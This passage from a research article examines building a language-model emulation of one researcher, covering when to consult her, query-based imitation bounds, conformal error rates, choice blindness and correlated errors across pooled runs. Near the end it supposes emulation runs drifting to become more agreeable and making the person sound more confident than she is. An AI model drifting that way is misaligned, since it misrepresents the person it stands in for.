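4. For each action, software finds the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives it. The imitator takes the action with that probability.
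5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the person and does what the person decides.

In symbols, with π standing for a model on the shortlist:

P(takes action *a* unaided) = min π(*a*)

P(asks) = 1 − the sum of these minimums over all actions

In an invented example, an emulation of Alice can either drop an explanation that has just needed its second patch or keep patching it. A strict model of Alice drops such explanations 90 percent of the time, and a lenient model 20 percent. Both models start with a weight of 0.5, and α is 0.01. The same kind of decision keeps coming up, and Alice says "drop it" each time the emulation asks her.

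| Answers from Alice | Weight of strict model | Weight of lenient model | Drops unaided | Patches unaided | Asks Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.182 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The lenient model gives the lowest probability of dropping and the strict model gives the lowest probability of patching, which leaves 70 percent for asking. Alice's first three answers change the weights a great deal but not the emulation's behaviour, because the lenient model is still on the shortlist. The fourth answer lowers that model's weight below 0.01. Only the strict model remains on the shortlist, so the emulation stops asking and behaves as the strict model predicts.

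### How strong the guarantee is

The imitator takes each action unaided with the lowest probability that any model on its shortlist assigns to it. So as long as the true model of the person is on the shortlist, the imitator never takes an action unaided with a higher probability than the person would. Asking the person can raise the action's total probability above the person's own. If the strict model is the real Alice, who would patch 10 percent of the time, the emulation at first patches 17 percent of the time, 10 percent unaided and 7 percent because Alice chose patching when it asked her. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be for the person.

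Cohen and colleagues prove several results about the whole run:

- The true model stays on the shortlist throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. In the example this is 1 − 0.01/0.5, or 98 percent.
- Questions become rare. The imitator may go on asking for ever, but its probability of asking shrinks towards zero.
- An event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, within a bound that they calculate. The less likely the event was for the person, the lower the bound. This covers runs in which the true model stays on the shortlist, and it requires the world to react in the same way whoever chose the action.

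This last result matters most for safety because it covers any event, however bad, whereas bounds like DAgger's assume a limit on the loss from a single step.

The bounds in these theorems are very loose, though. The bound on questions applies to the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking over the whole run. In the example, that bound is 120 million, but the sum over 200 steps can't exceed 200 anyway. The bound on bad events over 200 steps drops below 1 only for events whose probability under Alice has thousands of zeros after the decimal point. So the theorems establish what happens in the long run but don't usefully limit a run as short as hers.

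A simpler calculation from the same algorithm gives a more usable figure. The factors 1 + θ multiply from step to step, and their product is at most e raised to the sum of the asking probabilities. Consider a run in which those probabilities add up to at most 5, or about five consultations, and the true model stays on the shortlist. The chance that a given bad event happens in such a run is at most e⁵, or about 150, times its chance with Alice in charge. If an accident had a one-in-a-million chance with Alice in charge, its chance of happening in such a run would be below one in 6,700.

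Cohen and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a toy problem. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and each choice consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The agent says yes to each feature for each client with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client leaves if they have good evidence that someone else is choosing.

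Over 20 trials of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the agent an average of about 487 times, and no client ever left. Only about three eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so the imitator asked about roughly 4 percent of the decisions. This is far better than the theorems guarantee, but the problem suits the method well because the true model was on the list from the start and the same three clients came back thousands of times, so each answer was useful many times. A research run has fewer decisions, and they repeat less exactly.

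### Doubt as a cheaper signal

The toy problem was also easy to compute, because the 12 probabilities can be tracked separately. With richer models, developers can instead train several imitators on the same data and measure how much they disagree. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, combined this with DAgger. Their imitator acts only if it passes two tests:

- *Discrepancy*: the average of the actions that its networks propose is close to the expert's action.
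- *Doubt*: the proposals vary little from one network to another.

If it fails either test, the expert acts.

Menda and colleagues first tried each test alone on balancing a pendulum, with ten networks. The doubt test let the imitator act mostly in situations similar to those the expert had already labelled. The discrepancy test also let it act in scattered, unfamiliar situations where it agreed with the expert by chance. On a simulated running robot, with five networks, the doubt test gave better imitators for the same loss in the joint performance of expert and imitator. Using both tests was the most cautious option.

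This is convenient for emulations, because doubt can be measured without the expert's answer. The discrepancy test compares the emulation's decision with the expert's, so Alice would have to decide every step herself, and she would then have no use for the emulation.

The same team's earlier *DropoutDAgger* (2017) measured doubt with a single network, switching off some of its units at random and taking the spread of the resulting actions. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which concerns the control of moving systems, still uses EnsembleDAgger as a baseline. In that paper the expert supplies an action at every time step, which suits a person holding a joystick better than a researcher reading logs.

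Menda and colleagues' method assumes that unfamiliar situations are the risky ones, which is true if the expert normally stays well away from danger. They note that this assumption fails when an expert often has to work close to danger. For example, Alice might routinely delete large files of old results. Five imitators could all be confident about which file to delete, and a wrong choice would still do harm.

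For a language model, the ensemble could be several emulations, each given a persona description written from a different part of Alice's notes. If three would drop an explanation and two would patch it, the run would stop and the question would go to Alice. Asking one emulation five times is a weaker test, because runs of the same model can agree for reasons unrelated to her.

### What has to be true of Alice's emulation

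The theorems require the true person to be on the list of models, and Cohen and colleagues concede that in practice there will always be some mismatch. This is the most serious obstacle for an emulation. Suppose there are two models, neither containing the two-patch rule, and one gives a 90 percent probability of another patch while the other gives 95 percent. The lowest probabilities are then 90 percent for patching and 5 percent for dropping, which leaves only a 5 percent chance that the emulation asks Alice. It will most likely make a sixth patch, because all its models of her omit the same rule.

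In theory, the list can include every computer program that runs within a set time, with lower weights for longer programs. One of these programs might describe Alice very well, but it would be long. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, and if α shrinks in proportion, the bound on the number of questions grows about 16-fold. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a series of consecutive questions, which would quickly raise the true model's weight if the models disagree about the early answers.

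The method also requires computing the weights. This is easy when Alice chooses from a fixed set of options, because software can read off the probability that the language model gives her choice under each of the five persona descriptions. It is much harder with free text, because two descriptions may lead to the same decision in different words, and then almost every exact page is very unlikely under at least one of them. Adding up each possible page's lowest probability under any description would then give nearly zero, and the emulation would ask Alice at almost every step. Reducing each step to a few options avoids this, but Alice's own choice may not be among them.

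Alice must also answer about the emulation's actual situation. In DAgger the expert labels the situations that the imitator reached, so Alice needs to see the page with the five patches. If she gets only the emulation's summary, and it describes the explanation as sound "with minor exceptions", she may reasonably tell it to carry on, even though that would be wrong for the real project. Even with the full page, she can make mistakes. The theorems don't account for these because they assume that whatever the person decides is correct.

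A reply to Wentworth's post on imitating researchers describes a set-up that would make such questions easier to ask. The simulated researcher repeatedly wakes up at the same present moment, with a written record of all the earlier work but no memory of doing it. More realistically, the starting moment would move forward with the calendar. The AI could then occasionally query the real researcher to check that its predictions were still accurate, whereas nobody can consult the Wentworth of 2050.

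This works because the real researcher can read the record and be in much the same position as the simulated one. That gets harder as the record grows. To say what she would do next after a few hundred simulated days, Alice would first have to read several hundred days of work that she never did. The proposal also has no rule for deciding when to ask her. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm supplies one, if their other conditions hold.

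Finally, Alice's answer has to change what the emulation does later. DAgger retrains the imitator on each batch of answers, and Cohen and colleagues' algorithm reweights its models. If someone only types her answer into the context window, it may lose influence, as the persona text can, and the next run starts without it. To have a lasting effect, the answer has to be added to the persona text, the searchable notes or the fine-tuning data.

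The emulation must also draw the right lesson from Alice's correction. If she says only "drop it", she may be objecting to the number of patches or to something about the sixth one. In Cohen and colleagues' algorithm, every model that predicted her answer gains weight, and her later answers separate the models that predicted it for different reasons. A language model has to guess her reason from a single reply, so it makes sense to ask her for the reason too.

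### Why an answer can add what the notes lack

Alice's answers can give the emulation's makers new information about her, while the other anchors can only make better use of what the makers already have. In Cohen and colleagues' algorithm, only the person's own decisions change the weights. The emulation could drop a thousand explanations without consulting Alice, and the strict model's weight would still be 0.5.

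Ahn and colleagues found that, in Twin-2K-500, people's own earlier answers to a survey question recovered far more of the person-by-item signal than a model did from their other answers. But those questions were repeated in the same words, which seldom happens in research, so a ruling on one explanation may not carry over to the next. If Alice adds that she always stops at two patches, the emulation can apply that rule to explanations she has never seen.

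## When to consult the original and how far to trust the answer

Alice's time is limited, so suppose she agrees to answer ten questions during a 200-step run. The people running the emulation must decide when to ask, what to ask, and how much weight to give her answers.

### Ten questions for 200 steps

There are three obvious scheduling rules:

- *Fixed intervals*: Alice looks at the project at steps 10, 30, 50 and so on up to step 190.
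- *Uncertainty*: five versions of the emulation, built from different parts of her notes, vote on every step, and a question goes to Alice when they split.
- *Importance*: the run stops for Alice before any step that would be costly to undo, using a list that people wrote in advance.

The table shows how each rule would deal with four invented mistakes.

| Mistake | Fixed intervals | Uncertainty | Importance |
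|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4: sets out to explain the wrong kind of addition error; all five versions agree | Found at step 10 | Missed | Caught, if the list includes the choice of goal |
| Step 60: blames the wrong neurons; the versions split three to two | Found at step 70 | Caught | Missed |
| Step 118: overwrites the only copy of the network; all five agree | Found at step 130, too late | Missed | Caught |
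| Step 120: adds a third patch; all five agree | Found at step 130 | Missed | Missed |

The third patch doesn't trigger two of the rules because the emulation is sure of it and could undo it in a minute. Alice can find it only in a scheduled review, and only if she reads enough of the project to count the patches.

Scheduled questions also give a rough measure of fidelity. If Alice agrees with the emulation at nine of the ten steps, the 95 percent confidence interval for her rate of agreement runs from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. That interval is wide, but her rate of agreement at steps where the versions disagreed would be an even worse guide to the rest of the run, because those steps are unusually hard.

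Under the uncertainty rule, the emulation may also use up its questions by step 50, because nobody knows at step 30 how many split votes are still to come.

A mixed schedule could put two questions in the first 15 steps and one each at steps 50, 90, 130 and 170, and keep four in reserve for split votes and irreversible steps. It would find all four mistakes in the table, and the network would survive. Some reserve questions may not be needed. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without being told to, suggests choosing the most reversible option when the user's preference is unclear. Here, the emulation could copy the network before overwriting it.

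### Early questions are worth more, but agents ask late

Studies of language-model agents provide some evidence on when to consult, though these agents consult simulated users who are delegating a task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed a piece of information from each of 84 task instructions and supplied it later at a chosen point. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts.

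| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% of the run | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 40 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| Data source, short tool-use tasks | 33 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, code repair | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| Data source, code repair | 63 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

Learning the goal halfway through was almost useless in the short tasks, but in code repair it still helped near the end. The short tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10 percent of the run was the first or second action. We therefore can't conclude that Alice must state her goal by step 20, though asking about it first is clearly sensible.

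On their own, the agents asked late or not at all. Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Newer models also ask too little. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave phone agents a simulated user's activity history and 130 incomplete requests. Some of the missing details, such as the user's usual restaurant, were in the history, while others, such as the size of tonight's party, were known only to the user. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, asked for 44 percent of the details that only the user could supply, and about a third of its questions were unnecessary. Adding an explicit phase for questions made agents ask for more of the details they needed, but also made them ask more unnecessary questions.

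Limiting an agent to a few questions need not hurt its performance much. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), customer-service agents limited to between one and three questions kept 86 to 94 percent of the reward they earned with no limit. The limit was fairly mild, though, since agents with no limit asked only 2.84 questions per session. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the burden on the user by another 13 percent with little loss of reward. An emulation could likewise check its questions against Alice's notes and earlier replies, so that it doesn't use any of its ten questions on something she has already written down.

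### Choosing an error rate instead of a budget

Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, built a digital twin of each of 88 crowd workers from demographic facts and about 50 survey answers. The twin answered a new question if the model gave its answer a probability above 75 percent, and otherwise left the question to the worker.

The twins were confident enough to answer 51 percent of the questions. Their average error on these was 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 1.48 points for their unused guesses on the rest. Confidence therefore helped to separate better answers from worse ones, but the confident answers were still off by almost a point. The twins may also have been confident mainly where most people agree, in which case their lower error would be weak evidence of how well they knew the individual. Chan and colleagues didn't compare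 the twins' answers with the average answer.

They found the 75 percent threshold by trial. *Conformal methods* instead calculate a threshold from a chosen error rate. Suppose Alice has already made 99 decisions like those in the run, and software has recorded the emulation's guess and its confidence for each. An error is a case in which the emulation would have acted alone and chosen differently from her. The software picks the lowest confidence threshold for acting alone that satisfies:

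(errors among the 99 + 1) / (99 + 1) ≤ chosen error rate

For a rate of 10 percent, this allows up to nine errors. If the next decision comes from the same source as the 99, the chance that the emulation acts alone and is wrong is then at most 10 percent.

This is an average over all decisions, including those that go to Alice. If the emulation would act alone in 45 of the 99 cases and get nine of those wrong, its error rate when acting alone is 20 percent. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which applies such a method to reasoning problems, draws the same distinction.

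A low average error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) describes a test in which agents filled in the fields of software commands while an attacker tried to corrupt some of them. With an overall error limit of 10 percent, only 2.9 percent of fields went wrong, but these included every field under attack. A separate limit for each kind of field stopped all the attacks. For Alice's emulation, deleting files should likewise have its own limit, so that hundreds of harmless formatting choices can't offset a lost network.

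The larger problem is the amount of data. At an error rate of 10 percent per step, a run of 200 steps could contain 20 errors. Keeping the expected number to no more than one requires a rate of 0.5 percent. For that rate, the formula requires at least 199 earlier decisions from Alice with no errors among them, about 20 times her budget for the run. Steps in a run also depend on one another and may look less and less like the earlier decisions. *CORA* (2026), which applies conformal methods to phone agents, notes that both conditions make such guarantees harder to get.

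A conformal method fixes the error rate but lets the number of questions vary. Because so little data is available on any single researcher, it is more realistic to fix the number of questions at ten and leave the error rate open.

### What an hour of interviewing leaves out

Asking Alice everything in advance would be convenient. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested how well an advance interview predicts a person's later answers, using 46 adults. A language model interviewed each person for about an hour, asking ten open questions about their life and character, then three to five follow-ups based on the answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans. GPT-5 predicted their answers from different parts of the interview.

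| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Ten core questions | 39.5% |
| Core questions and adaptive follow-ups | 40.0% |
| Interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

The interviews made no reliable difference to accuracy. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, accuracy was 40.2 percent with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4 percent with the fixed ones. The sample is too small to rule out an improvement of up to about three points.

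Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine the 453 wrong predictions on questions with separate options to find out where the information was lost. In 85 percent of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. It classified the rest as cases where GPT-5 overlooked relevant evidence (4 percent), failed to combine evidence from different answers (4 percent), or drew the wrong conclusion from a relevant passage (7 percent). A second model from another company attributed even more of the errors to missing evidence, but no human checked either set of labels.

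The auditor also read the transcripts without access to the answers or predictions. It found relevant evidence for about half of the 782 person-question pairs, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation for only nine. Where it found evidence, the option it favoured matched the person's actual choice 35 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the most common answer.

Yet the follow-ups did help GPT-5 guess personality types. Its two guesses included the person's self-reported Myers-Briggs type 54 percent of the time with the follow-ups, up from 33 percent without them. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit traits but not decision policies.

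Park and colleagues' longer interviews improved survey predictions, but often because the interviews contained or implied the answers. The longer interviews didn't help with the economic games.

In an interview, Alice would probably say things like "I like simple explanations". Ben might say the same and still patch an explanation six times. Su and colleagues suggest using short scenarios that closely match the decisions to be predicted, and asking what the person has actually done. They haven't tested this, and their fixed follow-up questions, including one about breaking a personal rule, were a partial step in that direction that didn't succeed. Consulting the person during a run avoids the problem because they are asked about the actual decision.

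### A verdict, an answer or a reason

When the run stops at the sixth patch, there are several ways to put the question to Alice:

| Question | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "The emulation wants to add a sixth patch. Is that right?" | A quick verdict on one step | She may accept a plausible proposal that she would never have made |
| "Here is the project. What would you do next?" | Her own choice, including options the emulation missed | She must understand the project first |
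| "Why?" | A rule that may apply to later steps | Her explanation may not be what actually drives her decisions |

Alice's independent answer is the best test of fidelity, since her verdict on the emulation's choice only shows that she can tolerate it. When Chan and colleagues measured accuracy, they had the workers give their own answers before seeing the twin's.

A list of verdicts may also mislead the emulation. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) tested AI twins that hold first conversations on their owners' behalf, and found that twins who knew their owners' past ratings anchored on them. Similarly, an emulation that has seen Alice approve eight steps out of ten might approve most of its own steps, but if it also had her reasons, it could work out when to refuse.

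It makes sense to ask the original for her decision first, then show her the emulation's choice, and then ask for her reasons. The people running the emulation should check those reasons against her past decisions. If she says she stops at two patches but her notes contain several explanations with four, the rule she gave is wrong or incomplete.

### People who defend choices they never made

There is good evidence that people can mistake somebody else's answer for their own. In the *choice blindness* experiments that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and others began, participants choose between two faces, and the experimenter secretly hands them the one they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants in the original experiment noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and that many explained in detail why they preferred a face they had rejected.

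This also happens with opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor everyone's email now appeared to have agreed that they should be allowed to. When the participants read their answers aloud and explained them, they missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69 percent of participants accepted at least one. Even where they had chosen the most extreme rating on the scale, they missed 31 percent of the reversals. People who said they held strong moral views were no better at noticing the reversals than the rest.

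*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), a later study of Swedish voters, reported that participants noticed at most 22 percent of the changes made to their answers on political issues, and that their voting intentions shifted. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such shift in Argentina. Participants there were less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change.

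Wu tested judgments of AI text, a task closer to a consultation. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot responses, and on some trials the next page showed the rejected response as their choice. They noticed 9 percent of 200 swaps. These were brief judgments of unfamiliar text by people with no stake in it, so Alice should notice more swaps when the text is about her own research.

People can adopt a machine's version of their views without being deceived. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version of each paragraph from the person's rating, bullet points or text, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it in 23 percent of cases and preferred it to their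 own paragraph in 63 percent. In just over half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better.

Other readers didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted, but they thought the writers seemed more confident and more extreme in those paragraphs. Most of the writers had said they wouldn't want to appear more extreme. Warning a new group about such distortions didn't reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it. An emulation could therefore make Alice sound surer than she is, and she might approve its answer as a better statement of her view.

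Reading a suggestion may be enough to change someone's mind. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes an experiment in which people wrote essays with an assistant that suggested biased sentences. On a five-point scale, their views moved almost half a point towards the suggested position, and the views of people who accepted none of the suggestions moved too. This is another reason to get Alice's answer before she sees the emulation's.

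Even then she isn't fully independent unless she sees the raw results as well as the emulation's own log.

No one has tested how readily researchers accept the decisions of their own emulations, but the test would be easy to run. With Alice's agreement, some of the decisions she reviews could come from an emulation of Ben. If she approved those about as often as the ones from her own emulation, her approval would be weak evidence that her emulation is faithful to her.

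### Alice then and Alice now

People also give different answers without any outside influence. Su and colleagues included five pairs of dilemmas that posed the same trade-off in two forms. Participants took the same side in both forms only 33 percent of the time, while GPT-5, given the full transcript, did so 48 percent of the time. Some of the participants' changes may be reasonable, since the two forms differed in detail, but a single answer from Alice is still weaker evidence than it looks. One of the ten questions could repeat an earlier question in different words, preferably the question that most of the later work depends on.

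If her two answers differ, she may have been wavering or have changed her mind. An emulation built from, say, her 2021 notes and 2026 consultations could combine views she never held at the same time. Ning and colleagues include a simple version of this problem, in which a traveller who used to book window seats has recently chosen the aisle. They expect the agent to follow the recent pattern.

Whether to use Alice's current views or her earlier ones depends on the purpose. People who want her judgment on a current problem should normally prefer her present view and label older passages with their dates. People testing whether an emulation built from her 2021 notes is faithful need answers she gave in 2021, because otherwise they would count her later learning as the emulation's error.

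The choice is harder when the run has changed her mind. Suppose Alice now accepts four patches because the emulation showed her a case where the fourth one worked. If the evidence was good, the emulation should adopt her new view. If she was persuaded only by how well the log was written, the two will agree more often because she has become more like the emulation. Scoring the emulation against answers she gave privately before the run would reveal the difference between her old and new views, but someone would still have to judge whether she had good reasons to change.

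### When Alice has to do the work herself

All of this assumes that Alice has an answer, but on a new problem she may not. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often can't state a preference until they have learned enough to form one. In its shopping benchmark, where an agent has to help a simulated customer learn what to look for, none of five frontier models exceeded 56 percent accuracy. Even an expert like Alice is not yet an expert on an unexplained error in a particular network.

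Suppose the project would take the original person 120 hours to do herself. Answering ten questions at 45 minutes each would take her seven and a half hours, saving most of that time. But the questions that most need her judgment are likely to take the longest. If four of the ten each required three eight-hour days of analysis, the total would be about 100 hours, and she might as well do the project herself.

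The usual reply is that short steps are quicker to judge than long results. Alice could need weeks to check whether the final explanation is correct, but she can see in minutes that it has needed five patches and that she would have abandoned it, even if she doesn't know the right explanation. Her answer may also be useful many times if it gives a general rule that thousands of copies of the emulation can use.

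However, a series of acceptable steps can still lead somewhere Alice would never have gone. Each patch may look reasonable by itself, so she has to see how many came before it, which takes longer as the run grows.

Alice's quick answer may also differ from the one she would have reached after doing the work. After five minutes, she might tell the emulation to drop an explanation that she might have found good reason to keep after 200 steps with the same data. In that case, the emulation's choice to keep it was more faithful to her considered judgment than her quick answer. Short consultations therefore work best for habits she already has, such as when to stop patching, and worst for questions she would have to investigate. For those questions, "I don't know yet" should be an acceptable answer, and the emulation should keep both possibilities open until someone has done the work.

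## Combining several independent runs

Alice can answer only a few questions, but users can start her emulation on the same project as many times as they are willing to pay for. Some of the emulation's mistakes, such as blaming the wrong neurons at step 60, come from random sampling, and a second run may not repeat them. The hope is that combining ten runs will come closer to what Alice would do than a single run does.

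### What to do with ten runs

- *Averaging* suits numbers. If the emulation estimates the chance that an explanation will survive the next experiment, ten estimates have a mean.
- *Majority voting* suits a choice between fixed options, such as dropping the explanation or patching it again.
- *Selection* keeps one run and discards the others. It needs a score that picks out the run most like Alice, and it works only as well as that score.
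- *Restarting* begins again from the initial state, with or without notes on the earlier work. One fresh run can replace a spoiled one, so this needs no pooling.

Averaging can produce an answer that no run would give. For example, if half the runs would test 10 networks and half would test 90, the mean is 50. Pages of research can't be averaged, so somebody has to reduce them to a few options or ask a language model to merge them. A page merged by a model may sound more like the default assistant than like Alice.

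Voting has a good record on problems with one right answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B, now an old model, solved 56.5 percent of a set of school maths problems with a single line of reasoning and 74.4 percent with a vote over 40 lines of reasoning. A vote can succeed even if most runs are wrong. If 30 percent of runs reach the right number and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the right number still gets the most votes, but the vote fails if the wrong runs all give the same answer.

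### The error that every run shares

For an emulation, an error is the difference between its answer and the one Alice would give. Each error has two parts:

error = shared error + run error

The shared error is the average error over all the runs the emulation could make on that question. The run error is how far one run's error is from that average. Averaging many runs shrinks the run error towards zero but doesn't change the shared error.

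Let A be the variance of the shared error from question to question, and B the variance of the run errors on a single question. If the errors have no constant bias, the mean of N runs has an average squared error of A + B/N. The correlation between two runs' errors, taken across questions, is ρ = A/(A + B). Dividing the squared error of one run by that of the mean gives the *effective number of runs*:

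N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This is the number of fully independent runs that would reduce the error as much as the N actual runs do. For ten runs with ρ = 0.9, it is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9) = 10 / 9.1, or about 1.1.

| Correlation between runs | 10 runs count as | 30 runs count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

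This can happen even if the runs don't influence one another. If ten people weigh themselves separately on the same faulty scale, all ten readings will be wrong in the same direction.

### Ten forecasts from the same model

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had language models forecast which technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The projects were still collecting pledges, so no model could have seen the outcome. Each model compared the projects in pairs, and the number of comparisons a project won determined its rank. In a follow-up with 26 projects, four models made the full set of comparisons ten times. The study scored forecasts by the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

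| Model | One run | Ten runs pooled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2-chat | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Grok-4-fast, non-reasoning | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.30 |

On average, pooling made no difference, and none of the four changes was clearly larger than chance could explain. A single run of GPT-5-high scored 0.69, well above any of the pooled results.

This test slightly understates the benefit of pooling. One run on 26 projects contains 650 comparisons, which cancel much of the random error before anyone adds a second run. Csaszar and colleagues also use 0.9 as an illustrative correlation between runs, not a measured one.

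Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) later did measure it, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, and got almost the same figure. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. A model's runs were independent of each other on any one problem, but across problems the errors of two runs correlated at 0.906, because the runs were all too high on some problems and all too low on others. Thirty runs therefore counted as about 1.1 independent runs.

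Teams of thirty runs typically had 1.7 percent less error than a single run. If the runs had shared no error, they would have had 74 to 79 percent less.

Making the runs more varied hardly helped. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, quadrupled the spread of the answers but changed the team's error by about 1 percent at most. Letting the runs read and revise each other's answers cut the spread by 93 percent in teams of five but left the shared error the same. Accuracy improved about as much when runs revised their answers without seeing the others', and their answers differed more than before.

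The models had little room to reason, and none was a frontier model, so the correlation of 0.906 may not hold for current systems. The correlation also varies with the task. It was lower on a set of 15 questions about counting objects in containers, where pooling cut one model's error by 21.7 percent.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using several models instead of one makes their errors less correlated, but not independent. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the errors of two different models correlated at 0.591, so thirty different models with that correlation would count as 1.65 independent models. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy made 6.6 percent less error than teams that each used only one of those models, but did no better than the team that used only the best one.

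Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so this overlap may grow as models improve.

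Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, had 15 models vote on 305 multiple-choice questions. The vote scored 0.843, lower than the best single model (0.905) and three others. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. For two questions, the right option was "both" or "none", and all 15 models missed it.

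At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. This is very weak evidence of what the models know, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7 percent of the time. Manrique and colleagues, however, interpret the figure as collective knowledge that no vote can recover.

The vote did beat the models' average score of 0.746. Pooling the models is reasonable if nobody can tell which is best. For an emulation, a held-out test on Alice's past decisions could identify the best model.

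### Several runs of one person's emulation

These studies scored answers against the truth and did not emulate a person. Alice herself may be wrong, so a correct answer may not be hers. No published study appears to have pooled several long runs of one person's emulation and compared the result with that person.

The nearest evidence comes from simulated survey respondents. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 of them, each from the country, circumstances and personal values of one real participant in the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as these respondents. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer of people with that profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the real participant's answers.

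Real people with the same profile differ a good deal, but when a model answered repeatedly as the same respondent, its answers varied only 12 percent as much. Combining many runs therefore gives the model's estimate of a typical person with that profile rather than of the individual. On these figures, averaging away all the variation between runs would raise the correlation with the actual person by only about 0.02.

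Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations allow a similar estimate. Two runs gave the same survey answer 96 percent of the time, so a single run gives the simulation's most frequent answer at least that often. Voting could therefore change at most 4 percent of answers. Even if every change were a correction, agreement with the participants would rise only from about 69 to 73 percent.

Both estimates are for answers to single questions. Long runs should vary more because an early slip affects everything after it, so pooling has more random error to remove. But long runs also have more time to drift in the same direction, and pooling doesn't remove that shared error.

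Some of the shared error may come from models staying close to the population average or to the answers they would have given without the person's details. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models did this when they filled in personality questionnaires as particular people. More random sampling doesn't seem to help. In Ahn and colleagues' reanalysis of the Megastudy, raising the temperature did not improve predictions of how people differed from the average.

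### When all ten runs drift together

Pooling runs reduces the drift that comes from sampling, but not the drift from other sources. Suppose that by step 200 one run of Alice's emulation trusts its averages too much, another keeps cleaning the data, and a third has become fixated on one neuron. A vote among ten such runs would probably reject each habit, because each appears in only one run.

If all ten runs have become a little more agreeable and a little less willing to give anything up, as the default assistant might be, all ten vote for the sixth patch. Ko and Geiping's debates suggest that runs could shift together like this, since repeated conversations between copies of a model ended in similar ways.

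The persona text can also bias every run in the same direction. Suchecki and Florès found that their models relied heavily on whichever part of a profile sounded closest to the question. When the question was about personal responsibility for climate change, caring about nature accounted for 54 and 62 percent of the predictable part of the models' answers, compared with 25 percent for real people. If Alice's description calls her sceptical, every run may be more sceptical than she is, whatever the evidence.

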